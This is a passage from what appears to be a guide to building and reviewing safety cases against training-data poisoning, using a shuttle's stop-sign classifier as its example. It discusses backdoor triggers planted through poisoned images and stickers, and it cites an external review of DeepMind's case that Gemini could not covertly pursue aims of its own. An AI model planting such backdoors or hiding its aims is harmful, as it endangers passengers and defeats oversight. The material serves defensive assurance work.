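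This arrangement does not protect against two suppliers working together or a labelling firm that serves all three. The models also need to be trained from scratch or from unrelated pretrained networks. When they disagree, the company cannot tell from the vote which one is wrong, so the shuttle should slow down and treat the sign as unknown. Nobody has tested the arrangement on the shuttle's data, and disagreements could be frequent if, for example, one supplier took photographs only in summer.

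### Limiting harm at system level

The poisoning claim rules out only manipulation that makes the system hazardous, so evidence about the shuttle's behaviour can support it even if someone poisoned the images. EASA recommends designing systems to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

For the shuttle, the stored map of stop signs serves this purpose. The company can test it without knowing the trigger by replacing the classifier's output with "speed limit" at each mapped stop sign and checking that the shuttle still stops. If it stops every time, in a range of speeds and weather, the company can claim that a false speed-limit reading does not make the shuttle drive through a mapped junction.

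The test does not cover every kind of harm. A backdoor could make the classifier report a stop sign that is not there, and the shuttle might then brake sharply in traffic. Give-way signs, speed limits and temporary signs need their own checks. In aviation, EASA would still require the security evidence.

### The combined claim

Suppose the company obtains signed images and handling records from its suppliers, hashes the files during training, and runs a search that it has tested with planted poison. It also trains one model per supplier and adds the map check. It leaves out the 640-model vote because of the loss of accuracy. If the results are good, the strongest claim they jointly support is something like this:

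> The training program read the same 500,000 images that the suppliers signed. If someone had put a trigger of a kind we tested on 250 or more of them, our search would probably have found it. When the three supplier models agree on a sign, no single supplier can have changed the answer by poisoning its images. Even if the classifier is wrong, the shuttle stops at every stop sign on its stored map of Route 1.

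This is narrower than the original poisoning claim, which covers every way manipulated data could make the shuttle hazardous. The company should either limit that claim to mapped stop signs on Route 1 or find similar evidence for the other signs.

The parts of the combined claim are also less independent than they look:

| Common cause | Evidence that could fail together | Evidence that might still work |
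|---|---|---|
| A supplier's annotator planted the poison before signing | Handling records and signatures, which would look normal | The search, supplier voting and the map |
| The same firm labelled images for all three suppliers | Handling records, signatures and supplier voting | The search and the map |
| The trigger is of a kind that nobody thought of | The search and the planted-poison test | Supplier voting and the map |
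| One administrator controls the images, the hash log and the map | Hashes, access logs and the map | Signatures, if the company checks them on a separate system |
| The company made the map by running a poisoned classifier on video of the route | The classifier and the map | Signs that had no trigger when the company made the video |

The last row shows why the company cannot simply multiply failure rates. Suppose the search misses 10% of attacks and the map omits 1% of stop signs. If the two failures are independent, both will happen together 0.1% of the time. In general, though, the calculation is:

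P(both fail) = P(search fails) × P(map fails, given that the search failed)

If an attacker had already put stickers on the signs when the company made the video, a poisoned classifier could have left all of those signs off the map. The second probability would then be close to 1 for those signs, and the combined figure close to 10%. The company could remove most of the connection between the classifier's errors and the map's by having someone survey the stop signs on foot and storing the map where nobody who handles the training images can change it.

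## Reviewing the argument and deciding what to accept

The shuttle company can now make a narrower claim than "training data integrity is assured" and support it with several kinds of evidence. Someone other than the author has to decide whether that evidence is enough. How far the decision can be trusted depends on who that person is and what they know about attacks.

### Who the assessor is

Under the EU AI Act, the assessor of a high-risk system is often the company that built it. The alternative is a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left the main division in place:

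| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses. The provider loses the choice if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider, through the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI |
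| AI in products covered by Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI Act's requirements as part of the assessment |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft | Whoever the law on that product requires, under that law's own rules |

The amendments changed more for products. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the new law, machinery has moved from Section A to Section B, so the Act's full high-risk regime no longer applies to it directly. Under the new rules for Section A, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, but they can now do so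 only if the standards or common specifications they have applied also cover all the Act's high-risk requirements. Those requirements include Article 15 on cybersecurity, so a dataset standard alone would not be enough.

Under another amendment, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act now counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This could mislead a reviewer, because a file may show Article 15 as met without any separate document on poisoning. The reviewer should ask for the risk assessment behind that entry.

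Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars their assessment staff from designing or marketing high-risk systems. Notified bodies must also have permanent access to people who understand AI, data and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements include resistance to poisoning, so a notified body needs security expertise, though the article does not mention specialists in poisoning.

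None of this binds a provider's own staff under internal control. A company that assesses itself can still choose a reviewer who did not select the suppliers, prepare the data or write the argument, and who can reject the argument without asking the project manager. The shuttle is in the table's last row, so vehicle law determines who approves it, but the same advice applies to whoever reviews its safety case.

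At least one reviewer should know how poisoning attacks work, because a quality auditor can confirm that the label check followed its procedure without asking whether an attacker's data could have passed it. The team also needs a safety engineer, because a security specialist may not know which classifier errors endanger passengers.

### How well people review safety arguments

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it should have identified the danger. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The safety adviser was independent of the contractor and had relevant expertise, but supported the work without having read the contractor's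 reports.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for signs that it is, so Leveson recommended that they try to show it is unsafe. Reviewers can easily fall into this bias when data passes a check, because those who expect clean data will read the pass as confirmation.

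Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but in a shorter and clearer form called "risk cases". *Assurance 2.0* calls confirmation bias a natural concern and considers competent outside reviewers a good defence, although they usually arrive late in the work. Its own remedy is to search for defeaters while writing the case. Another reason to keep safety cases is that a written argument gives critics something definite to attack, whereas with a folder of certificates they have to guess what the developer inferred.

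*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) supports that last point. It reviews Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, and followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was unsafe. Because DeepMind had written down its premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, the reviewers could challenge it. They cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything.

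Reviewers can find gaps in a safety argument, but it is not clear what share of the gaps they find. To measure this, a researcher would plant known flaws in an argument and count how many the reviewers caught. There seems to be no widely cited experiment that does this, so nobody can give a reliable miss rate for human review. The limited evidence suggests that one reader is too few, since Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers found different ambiguities in the same safety case. In the DeepMind review, the members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems on first reading.

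*LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating safety case reviews, notes that reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do, and may have to extract the argument from the documents before they can judge it. Barrett and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on confidence, regard blind spots as inevitable when developers assess their own systems. Outside reviewers have biases too. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn of groupthink and of availability bias, which leads people to give too much weight to what comes to mind easily. As a precaution, they had each person read the case and write down doubts alone before the group discussed it.

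For the shuttle, each reviewer could list the ways someone might have poisoned the data before opening the company's register of assumptions and defeaters. A reviewer who reads the register first will probably think of the same ways as the company. Any item on a reviewer's list that is missing from the register is a finding.

### Six questions, in order

The first two questions below can be answered from the documents alone, and the answers may settle the matter within an hour. If they are bad, it makes sense to stop there. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues write that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

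1. **Which claim cites the certificate?** Trace every mention of the certificate, including those in summaries, to the claim it supports. It is a bad sign if the claim contains a word such as "integrity", "trusted" or "clean" that the assessor's report never uses.
2. **What does the certificate cover?** Read the clause and the full report, then compare the certified files with those the training program read. Be suspicious if the company can produce only the one-page certificate, or if the dataset has grown since the assessment.
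3. **Would a poisoned dataset also have passed?** Choose a small attack and ask for the likelihood ratio of a pass. A developer who replies by describing how careful the assessor was has not answered.
4. **Which adversary does the argument assume?** The case should state who the attacker might be, which data they can reach, how many items they can change and what they know about the checks. Trouble often takes the form of an argument that considers only outsiders, or only attackers who leave false labels. Ask the previous question again for the adversary the company names.
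5. **Which defeaters are open?** Read the closed entries too, because a company may have closed one by deleting a bad argument without supplying a better one. Gohar and colleagues recommend keeping the whole exchange of challenges and replies, since a rejected argument can tell an auditor as much as an accepted one. A register with nothing open and no record of any dispute probably means that nobody pressed very hard.
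6. **Who accepted the residual doubt?** Look for a named person with the authority to stop the system, a reason, and a date or event that ends the acceptance. "The project considers the risk acceptable" names nobody.

A company may be reluctant to hand over the register because it lists unresolved weaknesses. The company can instead let the reviewer read it on the company's premises, in which case the review should record what the reviewer saw but could not copy. If the company withholds the register altogether, the reviewer cannot answer the fifth question.

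Suppose that the company later gathers the evidence for its narrower claim: signed images, a tested search, one model per supplier and a surveyed map of stop signs. The six questions then give different answers for the two versions of its safety case:

| Question | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim citing the certificate | "Training data integrity is assured" | The quality claim only |
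| Coverage | 500,000 images, though the claim also takes in the pretrained network | The same images, matched by their hashes. The case states that the certificate does not cover any pretrained network |
| Would poisoned data pass? | Yes, 97.5% of the time with 250 false labels, against 98.6% for clean data | The label check would still pass it, but the company now relies on a search that usually finds the triggers it was tested on |
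| Adversary | None named | Staff at one supplier, who know the checks and may use correct labels |
| Open defeaters | No register | The past security of the labelling tool; the history of the pretrained networks; two suppliers working together |
| Residual doubt | Nobody has accepted it | The safety director has accepted it for Route 1, because the shuttle stops at every mapped stop sign |

As a last test, the reviewer can write a counter-case, a short argument that the shuttle is unsafe. For the later version, it might run as follows. A labelling firm that works for all three suppliers plants a trigger that the search does not cover. All three models learn it, so they give the same wrong answer. Workers put up a temporary stop sign that is not on the map, someone sticks the trigger on it, and the shuttle drives through. The company has to prevent at least one of these steps. Keeping the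 shuttle off the road during planned roadworks would do this, but would not help with a sign that the police put up after an accident. The reviewer should therefore ask how the company learns about such signs.

### Four outcomes

A reviewer may accept a claim as written, accept a narrower version, accept it on conditions, or refuse it. The reviewer should state which claim each decision covers, because different claims in the same safety case can warrant different decisions.

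**Accept.** The quality claim in the later version can pass as it stands:

Based on the certificate and the full report, I accept that the 500,000 images listed in Annex A met the company's requirements for label accuracy, completeness and representativeness on the date of the assessment. I do not accept any claim about whether the images were deliberately manipulated.

The last sentence matters because a later reader may cite the acceptance in the same careless way as the certificate.

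**Accept a narrower claim.** Here the company has asked for more than its evidence can support:

> I do not accept the company's claim that nobody has manipulated the training data in a way that makes the shuttle hazardous. I accept that a false speed-limit reading will not make the shuttle drive through a stop sign on its stored map of Route 1, but I accept nothing about other signs. The company forced that reading at every mapped sign, in the range of speeds and weather listed in Annex B, and the shuttle stopped each time.

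This decision rests on the map and the braking test, so it would stand even if the search for poison turned out to be worthless. A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still reject some of the reasons for it, provided the remaining reasons are enough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the AI evaluator METR's review of part of Anthropic's report on the risks of its models. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

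**Accept on conditions.** Conditions suit a claim that holds only while somebody keeps doing something:

> I accept the case for operating on Route 1, on three conditions. The shuttle does not run during roadworks or while the police are directing traffic on the route. The data manager compares the hashes of all training files with the accepted list before each training run. A surveyor with no access to the training images checks the map on foot every month. If any condition lapses, the shuttle stops until I have reviewed the case again.

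Each condition needs an owner and a way for the reviewer to check whether it has been met. Conditions should not postpone evidence that the decision depends on. A condition such as "The company will search the images for poisoning within six months" would let the shuttle carry passengers for half a year on an unsupported claim. If the search is essential, the condition should keep the shuttle off the road until the search is done.

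**Refuse.** The first version of the safety case deserves this outcome:

> I do not accept the claim that training data integrity is assured, because the only evidence is a data-quality certificate. Data with 250 poisoned images would have passed the same check 97.5% of the time, and clean data 98.6%, so the certificate is almost no evidence against an attack of that size. I have not found that the data is poisoned. The company may resubmit the certificate to support a claim about data quality, or provide evidence from a method that can detect manipulation.

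Stating that the reviewer has found no poisoning is fair to the suppliers, who might otherwise seem accused of it. The reviewer can also say what would change the decision, so that the company doesn't respond with another certificate of the same kind.

### Whether to ask for a number

A manager who has to approve the shuttle may want a single figure, such as "95% confidence that the safety case is right". Several methods calculate one by assigning a probability to each part of the argument and combining the probabilities. Researchers disagree about whether the result means anything.

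Graydon and Holloway (2017) tested twelve such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that the methods' proposers had mostly supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and got implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should rely on the methods to approve a critical system without further validation.

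An overall confidence figure can mislead. Suppose the shuttle's data argument has nine claims about quality, each with 99% confidence, and a poisoning claim with 10%. The average is about 90%, which looks respectable even though the argument barely addresses an attacker. Multiplying the ten figures gives about 9%. The evidence is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of formula.

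Bloomfield and Rushby replied in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2024) that the methods used probability where logic was needed. In their approach, a reviewer first checks that the argument is sound, with every claim supported and every defeater resolved or openly accepted. Calculating the argument's strength is worthwhile only if the argument passes this check. The shuttle's undeveloped poisoning claim would fail the check, so the reviewer would not calculate an average.

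This answers the example above, but the second step still needs probabilities from somewhere. Barrett and colleagues tried two of the approach's formulas on their seven-part fragment. One multiplies the confidence in each part, and the other adds up the doubts. With 99.3% confidence in each part, they give nearly the same result:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

The difficulty is defending the 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing human experts with a panel of language models so that others can reproduce the estimates. That would make the figures more transparent, but a panel can consistently reproduce a wrong figure. They also point out that the calculation assumes the parts are independent and must all hold, and that an argument with several different lines of support for the same claim might do better.

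Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues graded the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation rather than assigning probabilities, which they found too subjective for evidence so closely connected. DeepMind's tests gave moderate confirmation that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the dangerous ability in real use. The two reviewers who did the grading found the exercise more valuable than its results.

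For the shuttle, the reviewer should ask for numbers where someone has measured something, such as the error count in the label sample or the share of planted triggers that the search found. The company has not measured the honesty of a supplier's annotator. A single figure for the whole argument would mix measured and unmeasured inputs, and the manager could not tell which had determined the result. A sentence naming the weakest part of the case would help the manager more.

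### When to review again

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For a system that keeps learning after deployment, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This is reasonable for ordinary updates, but an attacker can exploit a planned update too. A safety case therefore needs a lower threshold for fresh review than the law sets.

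DeepMind's safety case was meant to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues objected that nothing measurable marked the limit. The shuttle's reviewer can set definite limits by listing the events that end the acceptance:

- The company adds or relabels images, or retrains the classifier, even on images it has already assessed.
- It replaces a pretrained network.
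- A supplier changes its labelling firm, or someone gains new access to the images, the hash log or the map.
- Anyone finds a manipulated image, a leaked signing key or a break-in at a supplier. The shuttle should stop relying on the classifier until the review is complete.
- Researchers publish an attack that the company's search would probably miss.
- The route changes, or the shuttle starts to depend on signs that are not on the map.
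- The standard behind the certificate changes in a way that affects what the assessor checked.
- Twelve months pass without any of these events.

When the 40,000 new images arrive next spring, the review does not have to start over. If the map and the braking software have not changed, the reviewer can keep the earlier findings about the braking test and return to the second question, about what the certificate covers.
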